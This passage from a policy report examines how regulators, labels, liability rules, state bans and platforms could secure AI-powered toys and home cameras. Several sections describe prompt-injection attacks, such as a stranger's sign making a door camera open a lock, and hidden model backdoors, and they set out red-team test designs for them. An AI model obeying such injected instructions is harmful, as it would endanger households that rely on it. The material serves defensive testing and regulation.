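The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law. It can order a recall and fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Makers have to provide a statement of compliance but don't need an outside test.

These duties would have stopped much of what Mirai did, but not the failure of Bondu's administration panel. The law contains no requirements for AI models, so a talking toy can comply even if its maker has never tested the model.

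Its brevity does have advantages. A company with no security staff can understand the three duties in an afternoon, and an inspector can check them without knowing anything about language models. A fourth duty, to keep strangers out of the product's servers, would be harder to check but would address the failures that researchers keep finding.

### Regulators that know one kind of product

The American regulators of medical devices and cars have specialised staff. Since 2023, a company applying to sell a connected medical device has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them. It can also approve planned changes to an AI model together with the device, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each change. European toy inspectors could use the same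 approach when deciding which model updates need a new assessment.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration doesn't approve cars before sale. Makers certify their own cars, and the agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In 2015, after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software.

An FDA-style review of every talking toy would be slow and expensive, particularly for a toy sold for only one Christmas. The approach used for cars costs less, but it depends on someone finding the defect first, and sellers of cheap toys are harder to trace than car makers. The FDA and the car regulator also each benefit from dealing with one kind of product, while an authority responsible for fridges, toy bears and door locks would have much more to learn.

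### Are language models a bad security norm?

Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, argues that language models can't meet the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act. If this were true of models in consumer products, regulators could simply reject every talking toy that uses one.

Ludvigsen, who teaches law at Durham University, describes five norms that security engineers follow. These include not relying on secrecy, following best practice and ideally the state of the art, understanding every part of a system, and being available when a customer needs them. Ludvigsen argues that language models break these norms because they invent answers and because nobody can fully see how they work. Even 99% accuracy would be too low for a security system handling thousands of requests a second, since it would mean ten mistakes a second at a rate of just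 1,000 requests a second.

Ludvigsen's argument is about companies that use language models to write or run security systems, so it doesn't apply directly to a toy bear. Most of the bear's wrong answers have nothing to do with security. Ludvigsen also claims that every requirement in Annex I demands a precision that language models lack. But those requirements apply to the whole product, whose ordinary code can supply that precision.

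Some of the legal and technical comparisons are also doubtful. Ludvigsen criticises the AI Act for requiring only "appropriate" security, which is weaker than the state of the art, and contrasts it with the Cyber Resilience Act. But that act's first requirement is also an "appropriate" level of security. The norm against secrecy requires a system to stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A model that its own maker can't explain may be a problem, but a different one, and anyone can download an open model's weights.

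A stronger objection comes from the norm that engineers should understand every part of a system. A toy maker that downloads a model can't explain why it follows one instruction and ignores another, and neither can the inspector. Ludvigsen recommends surrounding the model with other systems, going beyond the legal minimum, and sometimes not using a language model. Ludvigsen also allows that a small specialised model might be acceptable if simpler software supervises it heavily, though it might then be cheaper to do without the model. A regulator could apply this advice selectively, accepting a language model that tells bedtime stories and rejecting one that decides who may enter a house.

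### Do regulators have the staff and skill?

The European Union acknowledges that the Cyber Resilience Act will work only if enough people have the right skills. Member states must give their authorities adequate funding and staff with cybersecurity skills, but the Act doesn't specify how many staff. Governments only have to "strive" to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026. There seems to be no public count of inspectors who know how to attack a language model.

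An ordinary security tester could check many toys for flaws like Bondu's open panel. An inspector can also check whether the product and its documents match what the maker says the model can control. Testing the model itself takes rarer skills. Authorities can ask the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for technical help, and they could share tests of models that appear in many products.

The number of products is a bigger obstacle. A hypothetical national authority with 20 testers, each working 44 weeks a year and spending two weeks on a product, could test 440 products a year. If 20,000 different connected products were on sale, each would have a 2.2% chance of being tested that year. The authority would miss most insecure products, but testing 440 chosen at random would be enough to estimate the share that are insecure to within about 5 percentage points. Publishing such estimates would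 provide the reliable figures that are missing for talking toys.

A 2.2% chance that inspectors will test a product also limits how well fines can deter companies. In the earlier example, a toy maker saved $70,000 on average by skipping security tests. If inspectors caught and fined every untested toy they examined, the fine would have to be about $3.2 million to cancel that saving in one year. A large company could pay it. A start-up with $500,000 could lose no more than that, so its average loss would be at most $11,000 and it would still save money by not testing. Authorities could catch more untested products by concentrating on talking toys and door locks instead of choosing products at random, but they would need at least a 14% chance of catching the start-up's toy to cancel its saving.

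## Can labels and independent testing do the job?

Security labels get around the shortage of public inspectors because product makers pay private laboratories to test their products before sale. The mark on the box could also help buyers who can't tell a good product from a bad one, a problem Akerlof described.

### How the Cyber Trust Mark works

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer products such as door locks, cameras and baby monitors. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telephone services, owns the label, but private organisations do nearly all the daily work.

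| Who | What they do | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | Owns the mark, adopts the standards, approves and dismisses administrators | The FCC commits no money to running the programme |
| Lead administrator | Recommends standards, test procedures and the label's design | The label administrators, who share its costs |
| Label administrators | Grant or refuse the label | Presumably the makers, through fees |
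| Accredited laboratories | Test the products | Presumably the makers |

The maker of the front-door camera would have a laboratory test it and then take the results to a label administrator. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* (2026) explains that the tests must show that the product meets NIST standards. An official of the lead administrator told Collins (*U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, 2026) that the laboratories will test a product's mobile app and cloud services as well as the device. If "cloud services" includes administration panels, such a test could have found Bondu's open panel.

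A product either has the mark or doesn't, but shoppers can scan a QR code on the box for security details, the support period and privacy information (Langan, 2026, *FCC Commissioner Olivia Trusty to Lead Cyber Trust Mark Launch*). The code links to a public registry, which the FCC created in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). An administrator could update the registry when a product loses its label, but boxes already in shops would still carry the mark.

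### Three years without a label

No product has the Cyber Trust Mark yet. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the FCC wrote the main rules in March 2024. UL Solutions, a large testing company, was the first lead administrator. It sent the FCC its recommendations on technical requirements and label design in June 2025, according to Covington's *FCC Opens Application Window for New Cyber Trust Mark Program Lead Administrator* (2026). UL withdrew that December, partly because the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, was concerned about the company's ties to China.

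In April 2026 the FCC gave the job to the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected products. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) shows that staff were still reviewing UL's recommendations at the time. On 27 October the FCC asked for public comments on the label's design, the registry, renewals, checks after sale and complaint handling. The deadline is 23 December.

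Commissioner Olivia Trusty, who now leads the programme, wants labels on products in 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). That will be difficult because the FCC has yet to settle the security requirements and the test methods. Label administrators also need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for organisations that certify products, within six months of the FCC's standards taking effect. Until they are accredited, their approval is conditional and they can't grant labels, as the FCC repeated in August in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026). If the standards took effect in April 2027 and the administrators needed all six months, they could accept their first applications in October, just before the Christmas season.

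The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had warned that the FCC's plan was too complex, costly and untested, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FCC Proposes Overly Complex IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program*. The delays make the warning look reasonable, although the dispute about UL's ties to China had nothing to do with complexity. Makers may also hesitate to use the label because they could still be sued after a breach. CTA wanted a safe harbor for companies that follow NIST's frameworks, but Wiley notes that the FCC declined to create one for this label.

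### Renewal and checks after sale

A committee of interested parties recommended that makers renew their certification every five years, arguing that a shorter period would be a burden. FCC staff prefer three years because they worry that a longer period would leave customers with outdated protection. At each renewal, the maker would have to show that the product meets the current requirements, including any the FCC has added since the last certification. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home security cameras and products marketed to children, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), a Nextgov report. Those categories would include the front-door camera and most talking toys.

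A three-year testing interval suits a door lock better than a language model, because an update can replace the model between tests. Suppose the camera gets its label in January 2028 and an update replaces its model in March. If a new test is required only every three years, nobody has to examine the new model until January 2031. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act handles this better in principle, because a change that adds an unforeseen risk can require a new assessment whenever it happens.

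Checks after sale could find a bad update sooner if testers buy cameras in shops, install the latest software and attack them. The testers would still have to decide which products to buy. The FCC faces the same decision in its older programme for radio equipment, where private bodies certify devices and retest some after sale. In a notice about that programme, the FCC (2026) suggested that devices closest to the legal limits might be the best candidates for retesting. For the mark, this would mean first retesting the cameras that only just passed.

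### Is the model part of the product?

The FCC's rules cover the device and anything else, such as an app or the maker's servers, that customers need to use it beyond its basic functions. But they exclude "external third-party components that are outside the manufacturer's control". The FCC does not seem to have explained what this means for AI models, so we have to infer it from the wording.

If the camera's model runs on the device, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, even if the maker downloaded the model from another company. The model isn't external, and the maker can replace it. A model on the maker's own servers is part of the backend, which the rules name. A rented model looks like the kind of component the rules exclude, because the supplier controls it.

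A laboratory could still test parts of a product that uses a rented model. The maker still writes the system prompt and decides what the model's answers can trigger. The rules also cover the data connection to the supplier, so a laboratory could check that it is encrypted, but an encrypted connection can still carry malicious instructions to the model.

A maker that expects its small model to do badly could exploit this gap by renting a model instead. The FCC could close the gap by judging what the product does, whoever supplies the model. For example, a camera that controls a lock would fail if it opened the lock for a stranger holding up a sign. The laboratory would need only the camera and a sign to run this test, not the supplier's model weights. The result would no longer be valid once the supplier changed the model, so the maker would have to rent a fixed version or ask for notice of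 changes.

Counting the model as part of the product doesn't guarantee that anyone will test it against attacks. The FCC based the programme on NIST's 2022 baseline for consumer devices, which covers access control, data protection, software updates and similar matters but has no test for prompt injection.

### Labels in Singapore and South Korea

Singapore has had a cybersecurity label since 2020. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) rates devices from Level 1 to Level 4 (CSA, *Singapore and Germany Sign Mutual Recognition Arrangement on Cybersecurity Labels*, 2022).

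| Level | What the product needs | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No shared default passwords, and software updates | The maker declares it |
| 2 | Attention to security throughout design and development | The maker declares it |
| 3 | Software without common known flaws | An approved laboratory |
| 4 | Resistance to testers who try to break in | An approved laboratory |

The maker of a cheap lamp can stop at Level 1, while the maker of an expensive lock can pay for Level 4 and advertise it. But shoppers have to know that Levels 1 and 2 are based only on the maker's own claims. Level 4 testers might attack a product's language model, but the label doesn't show whether they did.

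South Korea's scheme has three levels (Lite, Basic and Standard), and all require testing by an outside laboratory. Singapore treats a product rated Basic or above in Korea as meeting its own Level 3, and Korea treats Singapore's Level 3 as equal to Basic, according to CSA's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany*. A maker can therefore sell in both countries after one round of tests.

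Singapore also has arrangements with Finland, Germany, Britain and, since June 2026, Japan. The British one is lopsided, which shows how little Britain's three duties require. According to CSA's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*, any Singapore label counts as compliance with Britain's product security law, but a product that complies with British law gets only a simpler application for Level 1.

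Hiverlab's *Singapore, 10 Nations Launch Global IOT Smart Device Cybersecurity Label* reports that over 800 products have been certified under Singapore's labelling scheme, while Narmadi's *Singapore* reports applications for more than 1,000. Both could be right, since not every application succeeds and the counts may come from different dates. Neither figure shows how much of the market the scheme covers without a count of the unlabelled products on sale.

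A voluntary label doesn't bind sellers who never apply, and careless sellers have little reason to apply. Singapore dealt with this for home routers by making Level 1 of its cybersecurity label compulsory, and it will raise the minimum to Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to CAICT's *Singapore* (2026). Routers were a sensible place to start after the Mirai botnet.

More countries are trying to align their labels. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative (GCLI)* (2026) lists eleven countries as members alongside the Commission, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not the United States. Several of them base their rules on EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices, according to the UK government's *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards boosting growth and protecting consumers*.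 That standard was a response to problems like default passwords, so countries that agreed on it would still have no common test for AI models.

### What an AI security standard requires

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, then developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both consist of 13 principles that follow an AI system from design to disposal. For the maker of the front-door camera, the most useful requirements are these:

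- Assess the threats to the system, including AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, and repeat the assessment when the system changes.
- Run evaluations again on any model taken from someone else, and justify the use of a poorly documented one.
- Keep a record of the data, models and prompts. Developers who release a model should publish its cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints and let the camera maker check that nobody has altered the file.
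- Test the system before release, preferably with independent testers who know AI.
- Treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

The requirement to repeat evaluations addresses the common temptation to download a model and rely on the developer's good test results. The rule on updates would also cover the camera whose model changes two months after certification.

The code fits household products imperfectly. It gives many duties to "system operators", the organisations, such as banks, that deploy an AI system and monitor it. The owner of a door camera counts as an end-user, so the operator's duties would fall to the camera maker. If the camera works offline, the maker may receive no records to monitor.

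Neither document sets a pass mark. One company could test for prompt injection with 20 attacks and another with 20,000, and if both recorded the results, both could say that they follow the standard. An auditor can check that a test took place, but somebody still has to decide what a good enough test is.

### A test for the front-door camera

A laboratory could test the camera in five steps.

1. List the threats. A stranger at the door might want the lock to open, might try to learn when the family is away, or might make the camera insult the next visitor. The maker has to disclose everything the model can read and control. For each threat, the laboratory decides in advance what counts as a success.
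2. Assemble the attacks. A published set lets buyers compare cameras, but makers can tune their products to it. The laboratory therefore also needs a secret set that it renews regularly, plus several days in which skilled testers invent attacks and revise them after seeing the results. The attacks should arrive as they would at a real door, on signs and parcels or in speech, and in more than one language.
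3. Choose the number of trials for each threat.
4. Set a pass mark that reflects the harm. A single opened lock should fail the camera, while one rude answer in a hundred may be tolerable. The camera also has to pass a test of ordinary requests, because a camera that refuses everybody would resist every attack.
5. Retest after updates. If the maker changes the weights, the rounding, the system prompt or the model's powers, the laboratory repeats the whole test. A repair to the wifi software needs only a short automated run.

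The laboratory should attack the camera as customers receive it, with its weights rounded and its filters switched on.

Running the trials would cost little. On a computer as slow as the Raspberry Pi that Google tested, a 40-token reply takes about 13 seconds. A laboratory could put a screen in front of the device's camera, show a new sign after each reply, and finish 3,000 trials in about 11 hours. Most of the cost would come from paying people to invent new attacks, and cutting their time would weaken the test more than cutting the number of trials.

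### What a clean result proves

Suppose the laboratory makes 100 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the true attack success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when *p* = 3%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3%, but it can't say that the rate is zero.

For a large number of trials, this upper limit is about 3 divided by that number. If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 such trials it could be 0.1%. But an attacker can try more than once. If the true rate is at the upper limit, the attacker needs only about a quarter as many attempts as the laboratory made to have an even chance of success. After 100 trials with no successful attack, that is about 23 attempts, which a patient attacker could make in an afternoon.

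The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. A laboratory might show ten signs ten times each and report 100 trials. If the model always picks the most probable next token and the picture doesn't change, it gives the same answer every time, so the laboratory has effectively run only ten trials. A clean result in ten trials is still compatible with a true rate of 26%.

However many trials the laboratory runs, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the set. It doesn't cover reworded attacks like those of Chang and colleagues, or a backdoor whose trigger the testers never use. The laboratory could honestly certify that nobody opened the lock in 3,000 attempts with a named set of attacks, or in five days of work by two experts.

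A strict pass mark can also be unfair to careful makers. A laboratory needs 299 trials without a rude answer to show that the rate of rude answers is below 1%. A good camera with a true rate of 0.1% would fail this test 26% of the time through bad luck. If the laboratory ran 1,000 trials and allowed up to four rude answers, the good camera would pass more than 99% of the time, while a camera with a true rate of 1% would pass only about 3% of the time. The larger test separates the two cameras better and would take a few more hours of machine time.

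### Who checks the private auditors?

The camera maker chooses the laboratory and pays it, directly or indirectly. A laboratory that fails many products may lose customers to a more lenient one, and mutual recognition gives makers more laboratories to choose from.

A maker can gain from shopping around for a laboratory even if every laboratory is honest. A camera with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the test with 299 trials. If its maker hires ten laboratories, the chance that at least one passes it is about 40%. The maker can then show the administrator a passing result and withhold the rest. An overseer could prevent this by having laboratories register every test before it starts and report every result.

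There is good experimental evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator to change the audit rules for a random group of polluting factories. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. For the experimental group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the results, published in 2013, those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is hard to know which mattered most, and factory emissions are easier to measure than the security of a language model. But a label programme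 could adopt all of these changes.

The FCC can also end an administrator's authority if the administrator loses its accreditation or comes under the control of a company on the FCC's national security list. The ioXt Alliance must submit audited accounts of its programme spending every year. It is also a conditionally approved label administrator, so it could recommend the test procedures that it and its competitors will use. The FCC makes the final decision and has rules on the lead administrator's neutrality. Those rules will matter once the recommendations affect anyone's costs. For radio equipment, the FCC went further in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), which updated the procedures for checks after sale and set up a confidential way to report concerns.

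A more ambitious proposal is to let private bodies write the detailed rules too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set the goal, license several private regulators to achieve it, and require each company to sign up with one. These regulators could pay for scarce AI specialists and change their tests within weeks. But competing for customers might make them too lenient, and the government would have to withdraw the licence of any that became so.

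A government would need a way to identify lenient laboratories. It could send every laboratory the same camera with a dozen planted flaws and compare how many each finds. It could also repeat some of the tests. If a laboratory has passed 100 products and 10 of them should have failed, retesting 5 chosen at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the 10, and retesting 20 has a chance of about 90%. A government without enough inspectors to test every product might still be able to retest 20 from each laboratory, and a small fee on every label could pay for the retests.

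## Can liability and sales bans make up for weak checks before sale?

A maker that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to test the product, even if no inspector or laboratory does. This duty to pay, called liability, also takes less public expertise than inspection, because a judge examines a camera that someone has already broken into and doesn't have to imagine, as an inspector does, how an attacker might misuse its model. But liability takes effect only after someone gets hurt, and only if the victim can win a case and collect the money.

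### How well liability has to work

In the invented example, security tests cost $150,000 and cut the chance of a breach by 8 percentage points. The maker skipped them because it would bear only $1 million of the $10 million in harm. If victims recover a share *q* of the other $9 million, a breach costs the maker $1 million + *q* × $9 million. Testing pays once a breach costs the maker more than $1.875 million, which happens when *q* is just under 10%.

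So liability can work rather badly and still change the maker's decision. But victims have to trace the harm to the toy, prove that the toy was at fault, and find a defendant who has money and is within reach of a court. If each step succeeds for half of the harm that reaches it, victims recover 12.5% of the total and the maker tests. At 40% per step, they recover 6.4% and the maker skips the tests again.

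Compensation is harder to get for an attack on a small model than for an exploding kettle. A burglar who uses spoken instructions to make a camera open the door leaves no broken lock, and an offline camera may have no record of what was said. The victim may not know why the model followed the instructions. The seller may also be a start-up with only $500,000, or a marketplace account that disappears a month later.

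### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Victims have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the maker was careless.

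The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and lists AI systems as an example of software. A model developer would therefore struggle to argue that a file of weights isn't software, as it might under the Cyber Resilience Act.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements, the needs of the intended users and the ways they are likely to misuse the product. A toy maker therefore has to allow for how children behave, and can't make an unsafe toy acceptable by printing a warning on the box. The maker of a defective product is just as liable when an attacker exploits the defect, for example by showing the front-door camera a sign that it obeys.

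Makers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect is a missing security update that they could have supplied. An owner who neglects to install an update may lose some or all of the compensation.

The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but liability under it usually lasts ten years from the day the product goes on the market. The Cyber Resilience Act usually requires at least five years of support. A maker that could still send updates but stops after five years may therefore be liable for harm from an attack in year eight. The wording supports this reading, but no court has ruled on it yet.

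### Who pays when the model is to blame

An injured person can claim compensation from the product maker, the maker of a defective component, or both. The developer of a commercial model could therefore be sued over a camera it has never examined. It can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the camera's design or in the camera maker's instructions. This defence may often succeed, because the camera maker connected the model to the lock.

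A rented model that runs on a supplier's servers can still count as part of the product if the toy company agreed to its integration. The toy company would then owe compensation for damage that the model causes if it is defective. Liability can therefore cover models that inspectors usually can't examine under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The Directive exempts developers of free open-source software from liability if they supply it outside any commercial activity, but a maker that builds the software into a product is liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that publishes a model's weights for free. Charging a price, or taking personal data for most purposes other than improving the software, makes the supply commercial. A licence that restricts how people use the weights might also fall outside the Directive's description of open source. A small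 toy company that downloads a free model could therefore carry the whole risk with little ability to test the model. That gives it a reason to pay for a model whose developer shares the liability.

The rules also help victims when the maker is outside the EU. They can claim from the importer or the maker's official representative, or, if there is neither, from the company that stores and ships the product. If a victim can't identify any of these, a shop has a month to name one of them or its own supplier, and becomes liable if it doesn't. Some online marketplaces have the same duty. If everyone liable is bankrupt, a government can choose to compensate victims through a special scheme.

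### Proving what a model did

Once a victim has made a plausible case, the maker must hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the victim shows that it is likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the language model works. The maker can contest each of these presumptions.

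A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If an inspector finds that a camera violates the Cyber Resilience Act, it could therefore be much easier for a burgled family to sue. A victim without an inspector's report has a harder case, which is a reason to be careful about treating liability as a substitute for inspection.

Makers have one defence that matters for AI, which is that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. A small company can't plead its own ignorance, and the defence probably won't cover prompt injection, which engineers have known about for years. It is more likely to work for a backdoor that someone hid in a downloaded model, although a court might decide that methods for finding or removing backdoors were already good enough.

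### Would leaked conversations count?

The Directive compensates people only for certain kinds of damage. Assuming that the product was defective and caused the harm, these invented cases show where the limits are:

| What happens | Compensation under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked robot knocks over a child, who breaks an arm | Yes |
| An attacker makes a toy terrify a child, who develops a medically recognised condition | Yes |
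| An attacker deletes family photos through a toy's app | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| A stranger reads a child's conversations | No, not for the leak alone |
| A burglar gets past the camera and takes a bicycle | Unclear, because the list covers damaged and destroyed property but doesn't mention theft |
| Hijacked cameras knock a company's website offline | No, because only individuals can claim |

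The Directive distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data and does not cover privacy violations unless they also cause damage it lists, so families could not have used it to claim compensation for the mere exposure of transcripts like Bondu's. They could still seek compensation under EU data protection law, but without the Directive's easier rules of proof.

Mirai's main victims would have done no better under the Directive, because they were mostly companies that lost business. The Directive therefore covers injuries well, though researchers have rarely traced these to hacked toys. Its coverage is weak for exposed data and harm to outside companies, for which there is much better evidence.

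### American cases after the fact

In the United States, the consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can act against companies that neglect security or make false promises about it. Its first children's privacy case about connected toys was against VTech. *VTech to Pay $650,000 to Settle FTC COPPA Complaint* (Stein, 2018) reports that in 2015 a hacker exposed data on 6.4 million children who used the company's services. VTech learned of the attack from a journalist, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Announces Settlement Involving Connected Toys*, and had falsely claimed to encrypt most of the personal information that users submitted.

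VTech paid $650,000, or about 10 cents per child. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the FTC alleged that one app had collected the data of hundreds of thousands of children, not millions, and part of the complaint concerned missing parental consent. But the sum is small even for a much smaller company. If the maker in the toy example were certain to pay $650,000 after a breach, its total loss would be $1.65 million, still too little to make testing worthwhile. VTech also had to accept independent security audits for 20 years. If similar audits cost the toy maker more than $225,000 in total, testing would become worthwhile.

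The FTC alleged in 2025 that an Android app from Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, had let another company collect children's precise locations without their parents' consent. The court order imposed a $500,000 penalty but suspended all of it because Apitor couldn't pay, according to the Justice Department (2025). Apitor will owe the full amount if it lied about its finances. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) noted that Apitor doesn't have to hire an independent auditor, unlike companies in many earlier settlements.

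Both penalties rest on a law protecting the privacy of children under 13. For most other products, the FTC can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. In 2013 it settled with TRENDnet, a maker of home cameras, after strangers had posted links to live video from nearly 700 of them. TRENDnet paid no fine but had to accept outside security assessments for 20 years. Ring, Amazon's camera and doorbell company, agreed in 2023 to pay $5.8 million, which went to customer refunds. When the FTC sued the router and camera maker D-Link in 2017, a judge dismissed the claim of unfair security practices because the agency hadn't identified anyone harmed by the flaws, but allowed it to amend the claim. D-Link later settled without a fine.

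False promises are easier to prove than bad security, since a lawyer can compare the privacy policy with the product. This gives makers an incentive to promise nothing.

A company with the Cyber Trust Mark would face the same risks, because the label comes with no safe harbor. If it did, a maker could use an old test result as a defense after a bad update. A court could instead treat the label as some evidence of care, but not as decisive. The EU doesn't give makers immunity for complying with the law either, except when the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

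### What insurers could demand

An insurer that pays for breaches has its own reason to check products. Before covering a toy, it could require a penetration test, logins on every administration panel, and a budget for updates. It could also refuse to cover a camera whose model can open a lock without the owner's confirmation.

Suppose the maker in the toy example had to compensate other people for the full $9 million. Without the tests, the expected payout is $900,000, or $4.50 per toy. With them, it is $180,000, or 90 cents per toy, plus 75 cents per toy for the tests. An insurer that based its premiums on these expected payouts would persuade almost any maker to test, even one that could never pay $9 million itself.

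But the start-up with $500,000 has little reason to buy such insurance, because bankruptcy already limits its losses. Governments could require insurance before sale, as they do for cars. The Product Liability Directive doesn't require it, but the European Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance when it first evaluates the law, around the end of 2030.

Insurers also have to distinguish careful makers from careless ones. If they charge both the same, insurance makes matters worse, because the careless maker no longer pays for its own failures. Insurers also dislike losses that happen together. If 100 toys each have an independent 2% chance of a breach, an insurer can expect about two claims. If all 100 use the same model and a flaw in that model causes every breach, the insurer gets either no claims or 100 claims totaling $900 million. The insurer would have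 to hold far more money in reserve or exclude AI from the policy.

### New York and California ban chatbot toys

Two American states have acted without waiting for lawsuits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on chatbot toys on 24 November 2026 (King 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). The ban starts 90 days after signing, on 22 February 2027, which is too late for Christmas 2026.

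The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) bars anyone from making, distributing or selling chatbot toys in the state. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. But the penalties apply to an "operator", meaning a company that operates or provides the AI companion in a toy. A court may have to decide whether that includes an ordinary shop.

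California's ban became law on 10 September 2026. It covers toys for children under 16 and ends on 1 January 2031, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The law's text gives no start date, but new California laws normally take effect the following January. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) also gives 1 January as the start date, so the ban should last four years.

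California relies on private lawsuits. A person injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). Retailers asked to be liable only if they knew that a toy broke the law, but the final text contains no such condition.

Security played a small part in both laws. Andrew Gounardes, the senator behind New York's bill, told an audience in March that there was "no way in hell" a teddy bear should contain a chatbot (City & State New York, 2026). Hochul complained of toys "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and talking explicitly (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). In a statement quoted in *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (Cluley, 2026), she did mention privacy, after first raising inappropriate conversations and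 manipulation.

Gounardes's first draft, also called *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), would have ordered a state study of many topics, including how toy companies prevent data breaches. The amended bill dropped the study. The California committee's analysis is almost entirely about harmful conversations and emotional attachment. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, lists data privacy last among the dangers.

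### Offline toys and toys already at home

Neither New York's ban nor the other state's law is limited to internet-connected products, so a toy bear with a small model stored in its own memory can fall under both. Some reports, including *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), describe New York's ban as covering internet-connected chatbots.

That depends on how the bear behaves. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers a toy only if it remembers earlier conversations or preferences, asks emotional questions unprompted, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. California's definition requires the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions. A maker could probably avoid both bans by selling a bear that forgets everything when the child switches it off. Such a bear would store less for a thief to read, and an attacker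 couldn't permanently rewrite its memory the way Azdoufal rewrote Eiliko's. But it could still have an insecure app or give a child dangerous advice.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objects that a ban gives makers no reason to compete on safety, since no level of safety makes their toys legal. Padilla answers that lawmakers need the pause to write proper rules. That would be more convincing if either law required someone to write them. Neither does, so both bans could expire without any progress on how to test a talking toy.

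A ban is at least easy to check. An inspector can recognise most talking bears in minutes, but no laboratory can yet certify that a bear resists prompt injection. Families also lose fairly little if a toy is delayed for a few years. A ban on small models in phones or door cameras would take away far more that people use, and neither state has tried one.

Neither law requires makers to recall or update the toys families already own. A company barred from selling its bear in two of the largest states may decide the bears already there aren't worth maintaining, and children could keep talking to them long after the last security update.

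## Can model developers, platform owners and retailers oversee the rest?

Private companies can often move faster than a legislature. Amazon and eBay both acted against chatbot toys within two weeks of an open letter from campaigners, while New York's ban on such toys has yet to take effect. A product maker that needs a shop, a phone or a rented model also has to accept the terms of the company that provides it. But each of these companies controls only part of the product, and none has to answer to the public for how it uses that control.

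### One service for every app

An app that uses a phone's built-in language model sends each request to a system service such as Google's AICore. The service can refuse apps that lack permission, and filter both the prompt and the answer. By changing one filter or replacing the model, the platform owner can protect all these apps at once, including those whose developers have never heard of prompt injection. Apple did something similar after RSAC's attack.

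The service could also limit how many requests an app can send, which would slow an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts. It could count blocked requests without storing their content, and a sudden jump in one app's count would be worth investigating.

This control covers only apps that use the shared model. Developers can put a model and the software to run it inside their own app, and requests to that model then bypass the platform owner's filters. At most, the platform owner can inspect that app in its store. An attack that gets past a shared filter will also work in every app that uses it.

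### Auditing an assistant that reads everything

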